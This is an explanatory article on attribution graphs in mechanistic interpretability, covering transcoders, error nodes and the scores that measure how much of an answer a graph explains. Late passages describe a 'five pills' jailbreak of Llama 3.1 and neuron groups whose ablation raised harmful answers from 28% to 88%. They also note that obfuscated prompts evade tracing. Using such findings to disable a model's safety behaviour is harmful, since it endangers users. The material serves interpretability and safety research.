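# Attribution graphs as evidence: what outsiders can check, and what error nodes and pruning leave out

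## What an attribution graph is and how one is made

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent parts of the model's internal activity, many with short plain-language labels, and each arrow has a number showing how strongly one part increased or decreased the activity of the next. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the current form of the method in March 2025, along with interactive graphs that anyone can open in a browser. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute and describe it in terms people can follow.

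Attribution graphs depict the language model only indirectly. Researchers first train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, and the graph records what that second network computes on the prompt. How good a graph is as evidence about the model therefore depends on how researchers build the second network and how they handle the places where it fails to imitate the model.

### The parts of a language model

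A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only by adding to this stream, so an analyst can in principle split it at any point into the contributions of everything added earlier, and the attribution graph method depends on this.

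Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much a position takes from each position before it. The head then copies over a transformed version of the information at those positions. The MLP processes one token position at a time. It is made of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

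Although a complete list of the model's parts already exists, explaining the model neuron by neuron is difficult because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

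It is still unclear how much of an obstacle this is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), researchers repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with raw neurons as the nodes and got analogous results. They acknowledge that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than learned features, but point out that learned features have drawbacks too, since someone has to train them.

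### Transcoders

Anthropic's graphs use learned features. A feature is a unit in an auxiliary network that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. The auxiliary network has many more units than its input vectors have dimensions, so a concept can have its own unit. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open tool for making attribution graphs, reports that there are often at least 32 times as many units as dimensions. Training also keeps all but a few units inactive on any given token. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the text excerpts on which it is most active and checks which output tokens it makes more likely.

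The best-known networks of this kind, sparse autoencoders, are trained to reproduce a model's activations at a given point. They help describe what the model represents there, but they don't show how the model gets from those activations to the ones at the next point. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It does the layer's job using parts an analyst can interpret, so the analyst can substitute it for the layer.

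A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP layer, and its features write only to the output of that layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used for Anthropic's graphs, has features that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. In symbols, let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The feature activations at that layer are

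$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder, a matrix with one row for each feature. The row fixes which direction in the residual stream the feature responds to. JumpReLU is a function that returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values as they are. The CLT then reconstructs the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

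where $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder through which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. Keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ and the formula describes a PLT.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared distance between the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, added up over all layers. The second is a penalty on active features. Each feature's penalty grows with its activation, scaled by the length of its decoder vectors, but a tanh function flattens it, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. Training therefore tends to leave a few features active rather than all of them weakly active. More active features would make the reconstruction more accurate but harder to read.

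The main reason to use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) is that it shortens the chains a reader has to follow. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A PLT needs a new feature at every layer where that happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLT graph contains a path of length seven in which every node is a Copenhagen feature, and the CLT collapses all of them into features at layer 1. For an analogy about capitals, they report an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter chains also break less easily, because a reader can't follow a chain past a feature that the transcoder lacks.

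Ameisen and colleagues use the same prompt to show what the simpler CLT graph can leave out. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another across layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is less accurate than the PLT graph if the original model does work that way.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, since a feature needs a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the nine-billion-parameter version, with five million features, they estimate 3,844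 hours. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode compared variants on the small model GPT-2. They found CLTs generally better even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

### From transcoder to graph

The replacement model is the original model with the trained CLT in place of every MLP layer and the attention layers running as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it predicts text on its own, using an 18-layer research model that they call 18L. To leave out trivial cases, they used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, which has ten million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched 18L's half the time. Errors compound from layer to layer because each layer of the CLT receives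 input that earlier layers have distorted and that looks unlike anything in its training.

A substitute that gives a different answer half the time is an awkward basis for explaining the original's answers. The next step therefore gives up on a general imitation and builds one for a single prompt, the local replacement model. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record everything. They keep the CLT features in place of the MLP neurons, and make two further changes:

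- They freeze the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors before each layer (the normalization denominators), at the values recorded from the original.
- At every layer and token position they measure the gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, and add that gap back in as a constant.

The local replacement model now matches all of the original model's activations and its output exactly on this prompt. Adding back whatever is missing guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

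Freezing has a second purpose. With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold inside each feature, and everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The whole thing behaves like one large network in which the features are the neurons, at all layers and token positions at once. The attribution graph is a drawing of this network. It has four types of node:

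- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each feature that is active at a given token position.
- Error nodes, which hold the gaps that the transcoder left. Arrows lead out of them and none lead in.
- Logit nodes, for the candidate next tokens. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten most likely, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$, and its weight is

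$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection in the local replacement model. The source feature $s$ writes vectors to the residual stream at each layer before $t$. These vectors travel forward along every available route (straight up the residual stream, or across token positions through the frozen attention heads), and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how far their sum points in the direction to which $t$ responds. The software computes this without enumerating the routes, by running the model's gradient computation backwards from the target with the nonlinear parts held fixed. A single backward pass yields all the edges into that target, so the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

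Because everything is linear, the edges add up. The sum of all the edges into a feature is its pre-activation, the value that goes into the threshold function:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature with activation 4 connects to a later feature with weight 0.5. The edge between them is 2. If the other features and tokens contribute 1.5 in total and an error node contributes −0.5, the later feature's pre-activation is 3, and if that is above its threshold, its activation is also 3. Nothing else enters the sum, so the full graph shows exactly where each feature's activity came from, although some of it may come from error nodes. Edges can be negative. In 18L's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football".

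The account is exact for the local replacement model and for the effects that the graph includes. It covers what attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why they attended where they did, because the attention patterns were taken from the original model. It also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds two arbitrary numbers.

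A full graph is far too big to read. Around a hundred features are active at each token position of 18L, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Software therefore removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output before a graph is published.

### An example: the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the acronym of a made-up organisation. They gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model added "DAG", completing NDAG. (The output token is actually "dag", because the tokenizer uses a special "Caps Lock" token.) Since the organisation doesn't exist, the model can hardly have memorised the acronym and must have taken the initials from the words.

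The simplified graph has the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top. Three main paths lead up from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote tokens with the right letter in the right place. The researchers labelled these "say D_", "say _A" and so on, where the underscore stands for any letter. The features above them are "say DA_", for the first two letters together, and "say DAG", which promotes the output itself. The features for "Digital" are active at the position of that word and the "say" features at the end of the prompt, so attention heads must carry the information between those positions, and the edge between the two includes that transfer. Each group of features also has an edge straight to the logit.

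Two further groups feed into the output. One responds to being inside an acronym and the other to an N at the start of one. Both make sense, because the model has to produce an acronym and leave out the N that the prompt already supplies. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly shapes the attention patterns, where their method cannot trace its influence.

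A box in the graph usually represents several features. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into a group called a supernode. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and "say _A" contains just one. People grouped and labeled the features by hand, and deciding which features play "the same" role is part of the interpretation.

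The claims so far are about the local replacement model. To test them, the researchers intervened on the original model. They took one supernode at a time, set each feature in it to the negative of its normal value, and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. "Say DA_" weakened when they suppressed "Digital" and when they suppressed "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

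The results varied in strength. Suppressing "say _A" at the standard strength barely changed the output, and the researchers saw an effect only when they set the feature to −5 times its value. They attribute this partly to the supernode having a single member, whose influence runs through "say DA_". For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers in which the intervention hurt the output most. They note that, with attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm the direct edge from one feature to the next. The more informative result is whether the effect continues to later steps.

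Another check tested which layers the effect runs through. According to the graph, the "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which sit at layer 13 and above. The intervention holds MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, so these later features can't respond once the range includes them. As the range extends to later layers, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink after it. This is more specific than predicting only that suppressing one feature lowers another, because it also predicts where in the network the effect runs.

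### What has been published

Anthropic released two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method and tests it mostly on 18L. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a CLT with 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the graph shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. In another case study, features for a rhyme word were already active before the model began the line that ends in it.

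The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in the paper come from these successes. They describe the graphs as providing "hypotheses" about the underlying model.

Alongside the case studies, both papers link to interactive graphs. A visitor can click on a node to see which nodes feed into it and which it feeds into, read excerpts from public datasets that activate the feature, and make their own groups of nodes. Anthropic put the code for a simpler version of its internal viewer on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it. It has not released the weights of either model.

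Two months later, on 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a library for making new graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had written it in the company's fellowship programme. Given a model with open weights and a set of transcoders for it, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it in Anthropic's viewer and lets the user change feature values to test an interpretation of the graph. At launch it supported two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

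Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, its public website for exploring the insides of models, so visitors can enter a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds without writing code. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 such graphs by mid-June. The site also accepts graphs made with other software and shows Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same interface. EleutherAI published its own implementation, a library called Attribute, and Goodfire built one for internal use.

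The first release worked with PLTs only, and support for CLTs followed in August 2025. In December Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, and in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* the team recommends its transcoders for work with attribution graphs. The package page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* lists these models:

| Model | Sizes | Available transcoders |
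|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | PLT; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1B | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B to 14B | PLT |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | CLT |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270 million to 27B | PLT |

Users can add their own transcoders. Neuronpedia offers a narrower choice, and Hanna and colleagues say it makes graphs on demand for Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen 3 (4B). In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen 3 (1.7B) that include attention nodes, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). This is the latest circuit tracer update listed in the site menu of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, which has posts up to October 2026. The newer posts are mainly about other tools.

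Outsiders can check a graph much more thoroughly when they have the model. Anyone who doubts a graph of Gemma 2 can rebuild it, change the settings, try similar prompts and intervene on any feature. Outsiders can do none of this with a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They have only a page of nodes and edges, which Anthropic computed with a CLT it trained on its own model, then pruned to a readable size and labelled by hand. The page is still much more detailed than a company's bare statement about how its model works, and outsiders can inspect a good deal of it.

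## Error nodes: the computation a graph leaves unexplained

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP layer's output perfectly, and an attribution graph keeps whatever is missing in its error nodes. For one prompt, the error at layer $\ell$ and token position $c$ is

$$e^{\ell}_{c} = y^{\ell}_{c} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{c}$$

where $y^{\ell}_{c}$ is the true output of the MLP and $\hat{y}^{\ell}_{c}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The error is a vector with as many numbers as the MLP output itself, and the full graph has one error node for each layer and position. 18L has 17 layers with an MLP, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes.

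Edges out of an error node work like other edges, so a reader can see how much each error node raised or lowered the activation of each later feature.

### Why the match with the original is exact

The local replacement model adds the error back to the reconstruction at every layer. The first MLP layer receives the same input as in the original model, so the features have the right activations, and reconstruction plus error equals the true output: $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. With attention frozen, the next layer also receives its original input, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits.

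Exact agreement between the local replacement model and the original model is not evidence that the features explain anything, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder's reconstruction misses. If a transcoder's features never activated, its reconstruction would be zero and the error would be the whole MLP output. The graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and logits, but the two models would still agree exactly.

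The agreement also holds only for the prompt used to build the graph. Suppose an MLP layer outputs (3, −1) at some position and the transcoder produces (2.5, −0.4). The stored error is (0.5, −0.6). On another prompt, the layer outputs (1, 2) and the transcoder produces (1.2, 1.5). Adding the stored error gives (1.7, 0.9), which is further from the layer's output than the transcoder's output alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) likewise says of its Qwen 3 graphs that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original, "but only on the given input".

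A milder version of this problem arises when a researcher changes a feature but keeps the errors at their old values. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives indirect evidence that the errors would change too in the real model. Li changed one feature at a time in small Pythia models and checked which sparse autoencoder features at the next layer switched on or off. When decoded back into activations, those switches amounted to a larger change than the one in the model's actual activations. This suggests that the error, the part of the activation the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, had also shifted and offset some of the decoded change.

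### How large the errors are

The replacement model without any correction is a better guide to what the transcoder has learned. With the largest CLT, its top prediction matched 18L's on half of the test tokens. Ameisen and colleagues drew these tokens at random from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books, and used only those that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One passage is a patent sentence ending in "is optically", where the next word is "coupled", and another is dialogue ending in "Good", where the next word is "luck".

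Because of this selection, the 50% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. Leaving out the tokens on which 18L was most confident probably made the test harder, since a confident prediction can survive a lot of distortion. The effect of leaving out 18L's mistakes is harder to guess. The measure is also all or nothing, so a replacement model fails even if it narrowly ranks the right token second. In the replacement model, an error in an early layer can also distort every later layer, whereas in an attribution graph the error terms correct the input to each layer. A graph may therefore capture more of the computation than the 50% figure suggests.

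Reconstruction error is a less demanding measure, because it compares the transcoder's output with the MLP's. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error, averaged over layers, of about 11.5% for 18L, using a CLT with ten million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token. Larger CLTs did better on both models, but the CLT for Haiku, the model in most of Anthropic's case studies, is less accurate than the one for 18L.

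These percentages may make the errors sound smaller than they are. Researchers usually calculate such figures by dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the true outputs. If these percentages were calculated that way, the typical error vector in Haiku would be about 0.47 (the square root of 0.217) times as long as the typical distance of an MLP output from its average.

The percentages also don't measure the share of an answer that comes from error nodes. A small error can affect the answer more than a large one if later features respond more strongly to its direction. In their joint post on replications, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the uncorrected replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share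 of unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after).

They had hoped that this would also make error nodes less important in the graphs, but the replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs from the prompt through features alone, fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement model was now clearly better at imitating GPT-2's outputs, yet the graphs were no more complete. The drop in the score is small, and they note that different training settings might have avoided it.

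### Where tracing stops

Error nodes have no incoming edges. In the words of Ameisen and colleagues, they "pop out of nowhere". The nodes for the prompt's tokens have no incoming edges either, but they are where the computation begins, while a reader who traces the graph back to an error node has stopped partway through. The original MLP computed this part of its output from its input, just like the rest, so the error has causes among the earlier tokens and features. The transcoder provides no readable rule connecting the error to those causes, and the local replacement model treats the error as a constant.

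Suppose a feature gets most of its input from an error node at layer 9. The reader knows which layer and token position the input came from and how strong it was, but has no label or text excerpts for it. Error nodes also have no incoming edges. If a feature at layer 3 acts on the output mainly through the part of layer 9 that the transcoder failed to reproduce, the graph leaves out that effect and makes the feature look less important than it is.

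Ameisen and colleagues publish one case in which errors make the graph useless. The prompt is a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro, a small program that runs inside a document, with the rest of the request scrambled: "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". The longest jumble is an anagram of "exfiltrates", so this is a request for malware that steals passwords, which the model refused.

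To find out why, a reader would start from the refusal and work backwards. Features related to refusing are active at the end of the prompt, on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Their inputs should lead back to the words that triggered them. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the reader can't trace the refusal any further.

Haiku may have unscrambled the request and recognised it as password theft. Or it may have reacted to "pASWORdS" in the same sentence as "macro", or to the strange capitals. The graph can't show which explanation is right. If the capitals caused the refusal, the model might refuse a harmless request typed in the same way, and might comply with a harmful one disguised without them.

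Ameisen and colleagues don't find the errors surprising, because the prompt is so unlike the text they trained the CLT on. That explanation is reasonable, but it points to a problem for anyone who wants to use the graphs for safety. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look odd too, so errors could be most common on the prompts that a safety reviewer wants explained. A single example can't show how often this happens, but Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint post that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

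### Noise or structure

A reader could safely ignore the errors if they were random noise that cancelled out or had no effect on later layers. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from sparse autoencoders, whose error is the difference between an activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Researchers often call this error "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error can be predicted from the activation. For each of the public Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 autoencoders they studied, they fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 tokens of text, then checked it on another 97,000. The map would have failed if the errors were noise unrelated to what the model was processing, but it explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The size of the error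 was easier to predict than its direction, with a linear fit explaining 70% to 95% of the variation. Large autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Gemma 2 (9B) also became worse at predicting text when Engels and colleagues replaced one of its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. Each part restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size.

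One older argument that the errors have structure has become weaker. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that autoencoder errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found that this gap disappears when the errors are compared with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors are therefore not unusually harmful, but this result doesn't make them safe to ignore, because a change toward another real activation is hardly noise.

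Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to CLTs that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. The autoencoder results suggest that a larger dictionary of features would reduce only part of the error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linear part shrank as autoencoders grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed.

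They suspect that most of the nonlinear part doesn't consist of features that a larger autoencoder would learn. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are modest. If the pattern holds for transcoders, larger ones will shrink the error nodes but never eliminate them.

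Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at one layer of Gemma 2 (9B) from the autoencoder outputs of the components just before it. This amounts to giving an error node some incoming edges. The predictions explained at most about 10% of the total error, so a reader could trace the computation a little further back, but most of the error would still have no visible cause.

These findings may not carry over fully to transcoders, since predicting a layer's output is harder than copying an activation. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues gave PLTs a skip connection, a linear route from the layer's input to its output that bypasses the features. This lowered the reconstruction error at the same number of active features, so some of what the sparse features leave out is a linear function of the input, which partly parallels the result for autoencoders.

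On GPT-2, however, skip connections didn't improve the graphs. A linear skip connection passes on everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers, and Lindsey and colleagues believe this amplified the effect of those errors in later layers. On Llama 3.2 (1B), skip connections did help overall, though less than CLTs did.

Some researchers treat the amount of error as potentially informative. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a classifier to detect faulty reasoning steps, and the classifier's many inputs include the total and mean influence of error nodes.

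### Tracing neurons instead

Error nodes exist because a transcoder replaces the MLP, and researchers can avoid them by tracing the model's own neurons. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes its activation times a fixed vector, so nothing has to be reconstructed and there is no leftover error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses this approach. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use it in *ADAG*, a follow-up that automates the interpretation. The nodes in their graphs are input tokens, neurons and logits.

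Neurons are harder to trace than transcoder features. A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, whereas a neuron in a model like Llama 3.1 multiplies two quantities, one of which has first gone through a smooth curve. To get edges that add up, the researchers leave the forward computation unchanged and simplify the backward pass they use to calculate contributions. They treat the attention patterns, the normalization and the effect of the curve as constants. Where two quantities multiply, they give each half of the credit.

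Under these rules, the contributions to a logit add up exactly to that logit. This agreement is also built in, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. Splitting the credit in half is a convention, and an edge calculated this way may not match what happens when someone changes the neuron. The researchers therefore test their circuits by intervening on the original model.

Neuron graphs also leave out some computation. In their work on state capitals, the researchers keep only neurons whose contribution is at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits, which excludes a large number of neurons with small contributions. Anyone with the model can lower the threshold and inspect these neurons one at a time, which isn't possible with an error node. But the finished graph has no node for the excluded neurons, so its lack of error nodes doesn't mean it is complete.

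*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives an idea of how large the graphs are. In a test of subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The parents are", the researchers kept about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 (8B) and set all the others to their average activations. The model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. When they selected individual connections as well, they needed about 100,000 edges to retain more than 80% of that preference.

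The automatic procedure found 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

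In Anthropic's own comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder, CLTs and PLTs, did substantially better than neurons on every measure. But they set weakly active neurons to zero, which creates a reconstruction error that the full set of neurons doesn't have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* objects that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which keeps all the neurons. Until someone runs that comparison on the same model and prompts, it is hard to say how much of the transcoders' advantage is real.

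Arora and colleagues try to make neuron graphs readable by automating the grouping and labelling. Their method, ADAG, groups neurons that respond to similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output. Language models then propose labels and score them by how well they predict a group's behaviour. On eight groups assembled by hand, the automatic labels for inputs scored about as well as an expert's (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic labels for outputs scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

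For a set of questions about state capitals, ADAG produced 64 groups. On the Dallas question, setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Zeroing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Most groups had little effect on their own. For example, zeroing "Hawaii Hilo" left "Austin" at 96.5%, and the full diagram contains many such weak groups about other states. To keep the main diagram legible, Arora and colleagues show only the 50 strongest edges between groups and omit groups left without any.

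ADAG has also produced useful results on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. A user in a hurry has five pills left over and can't remember which to take, and Llama 3.1 (8B) sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of the prompt and found a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills". ADAG labelled the group "pills safety redirect", and setting its activations to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to "ridiculous", raised the rate to 90%.

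Both groups lead back to particular words in the prompt, a link that the graph of Haiku's refusal could not show. The two cases are not directly comparable, because they involve different models and the pills prompt is in ordinary English, while the malware request is scrambled. Nobody has yet published a neuron graph for the malware request, and only Anthropic could make one for Haiku.

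## Completeness and replacement scores: putting a number on what is explained

The malware request is an extreme case, but every transcoder graph has error nodes, so readers need a way to tell a graph with minor gaps from one that leaves most of the answer unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two measures for this, the completeness score and the replacement score. Both run from 0 to 1 and are higher when less of the graph depends on error nodes. The same graph can get very different values on the two, because completeness is based on each node's direct inputs and the replacement score on whole chains from the prompt to the output.

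### Influence

Both scores are built on influence, which measures how strongly one node affects another through all the paths between them. The calculation starts from the edge weights. Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs, then scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A_{s \to t}$ is the original edge from source $s$ to target $t$, its scaled version is

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

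The feature in the earlier example received 2 from one feature, 1.5 from other features and tokens, and −0.5 from an error node. If the 1.5 comes from a single node, the absolute values add up to 4 and the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values in their published pseudocode, but they also mention the option of setting negative edges to zero. The shares would then be 0.57, 0.43 and 0, and the error node would drop out of the calculation.

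The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of $s$ on $t$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from $s$ to $t$. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, then $A^2$ contains the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths and so on, so the matrix of influences is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the software averages over them, weighting each by its probability.

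We can think of a node's influence on the output as the probability that a random backward trace reaches it. The trace starts at the output and, at each node, moves to one of that node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share. Every trace ends at an input token or an error node, because these have no inputs of their own.

### The two scores

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper on training CLTs, write both scores out as formulas. The replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens on the output $t$:

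$$R = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

where $E$ is the set of embedding nodes. The remainder, $1 - R$, is the total influence of the error nodes. In terms of random traces, $R$ is the share of traces that get all the way back to the prompt.

For completeness, let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from tokens and features, as opposed to error nodes. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

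$$C = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

The weight $w_v$ is the node's influence on the output, and the output itself has weight 1. Completeness is the share of steps in the random traces that land on something other than an error node. It is more lenient than the replacement score because a node that gets 80% of its input from features counts as 80% explained, even if those features get most of their own input from error nodes.

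### A small example

Take a graph with one input token, two features and one output, in which the nodes get their input in these shares:

| Node | From the input | From F1 | From F2 | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every node gets 0.2 of its input from error nodes, so completeness is 0.80 whatever the weights are. For the replacement score, add up the paths that start at the input:

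- Input to F1 to output: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Input to F2 to output: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Input to F1 to F2 to output: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

The replacement score is therefore 0.59. The other 0.41 starts at error nodes: 0.20 goes straight into the output, 0.10 enters at F2, and 0.11 enters at F1. Error nodes supply at most a fifth of any node's input but account for two-fifths of the influence on the output, because the unexplained shares compound along each path.

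### Why path length matters

A simple chain shows the compounding. Suppose each node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. With two steps from input to output, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four steps, it is 0.41. Completeness is 0.80 in both cases.

The definitions imply an exact relation between the two scores. A random trace that fails to reach the prompt contains exactly one step onto an error node, and a trace that succeeds contains none. So if $L$ is the average number of steps in a trace, including the traces that stop early,

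$$1 - R = L\,(1 - C)$$

In the small example, $L$ is 2.05, and 2.05 × 0.2 gives the 0.41 that the graph leaves unexplained.

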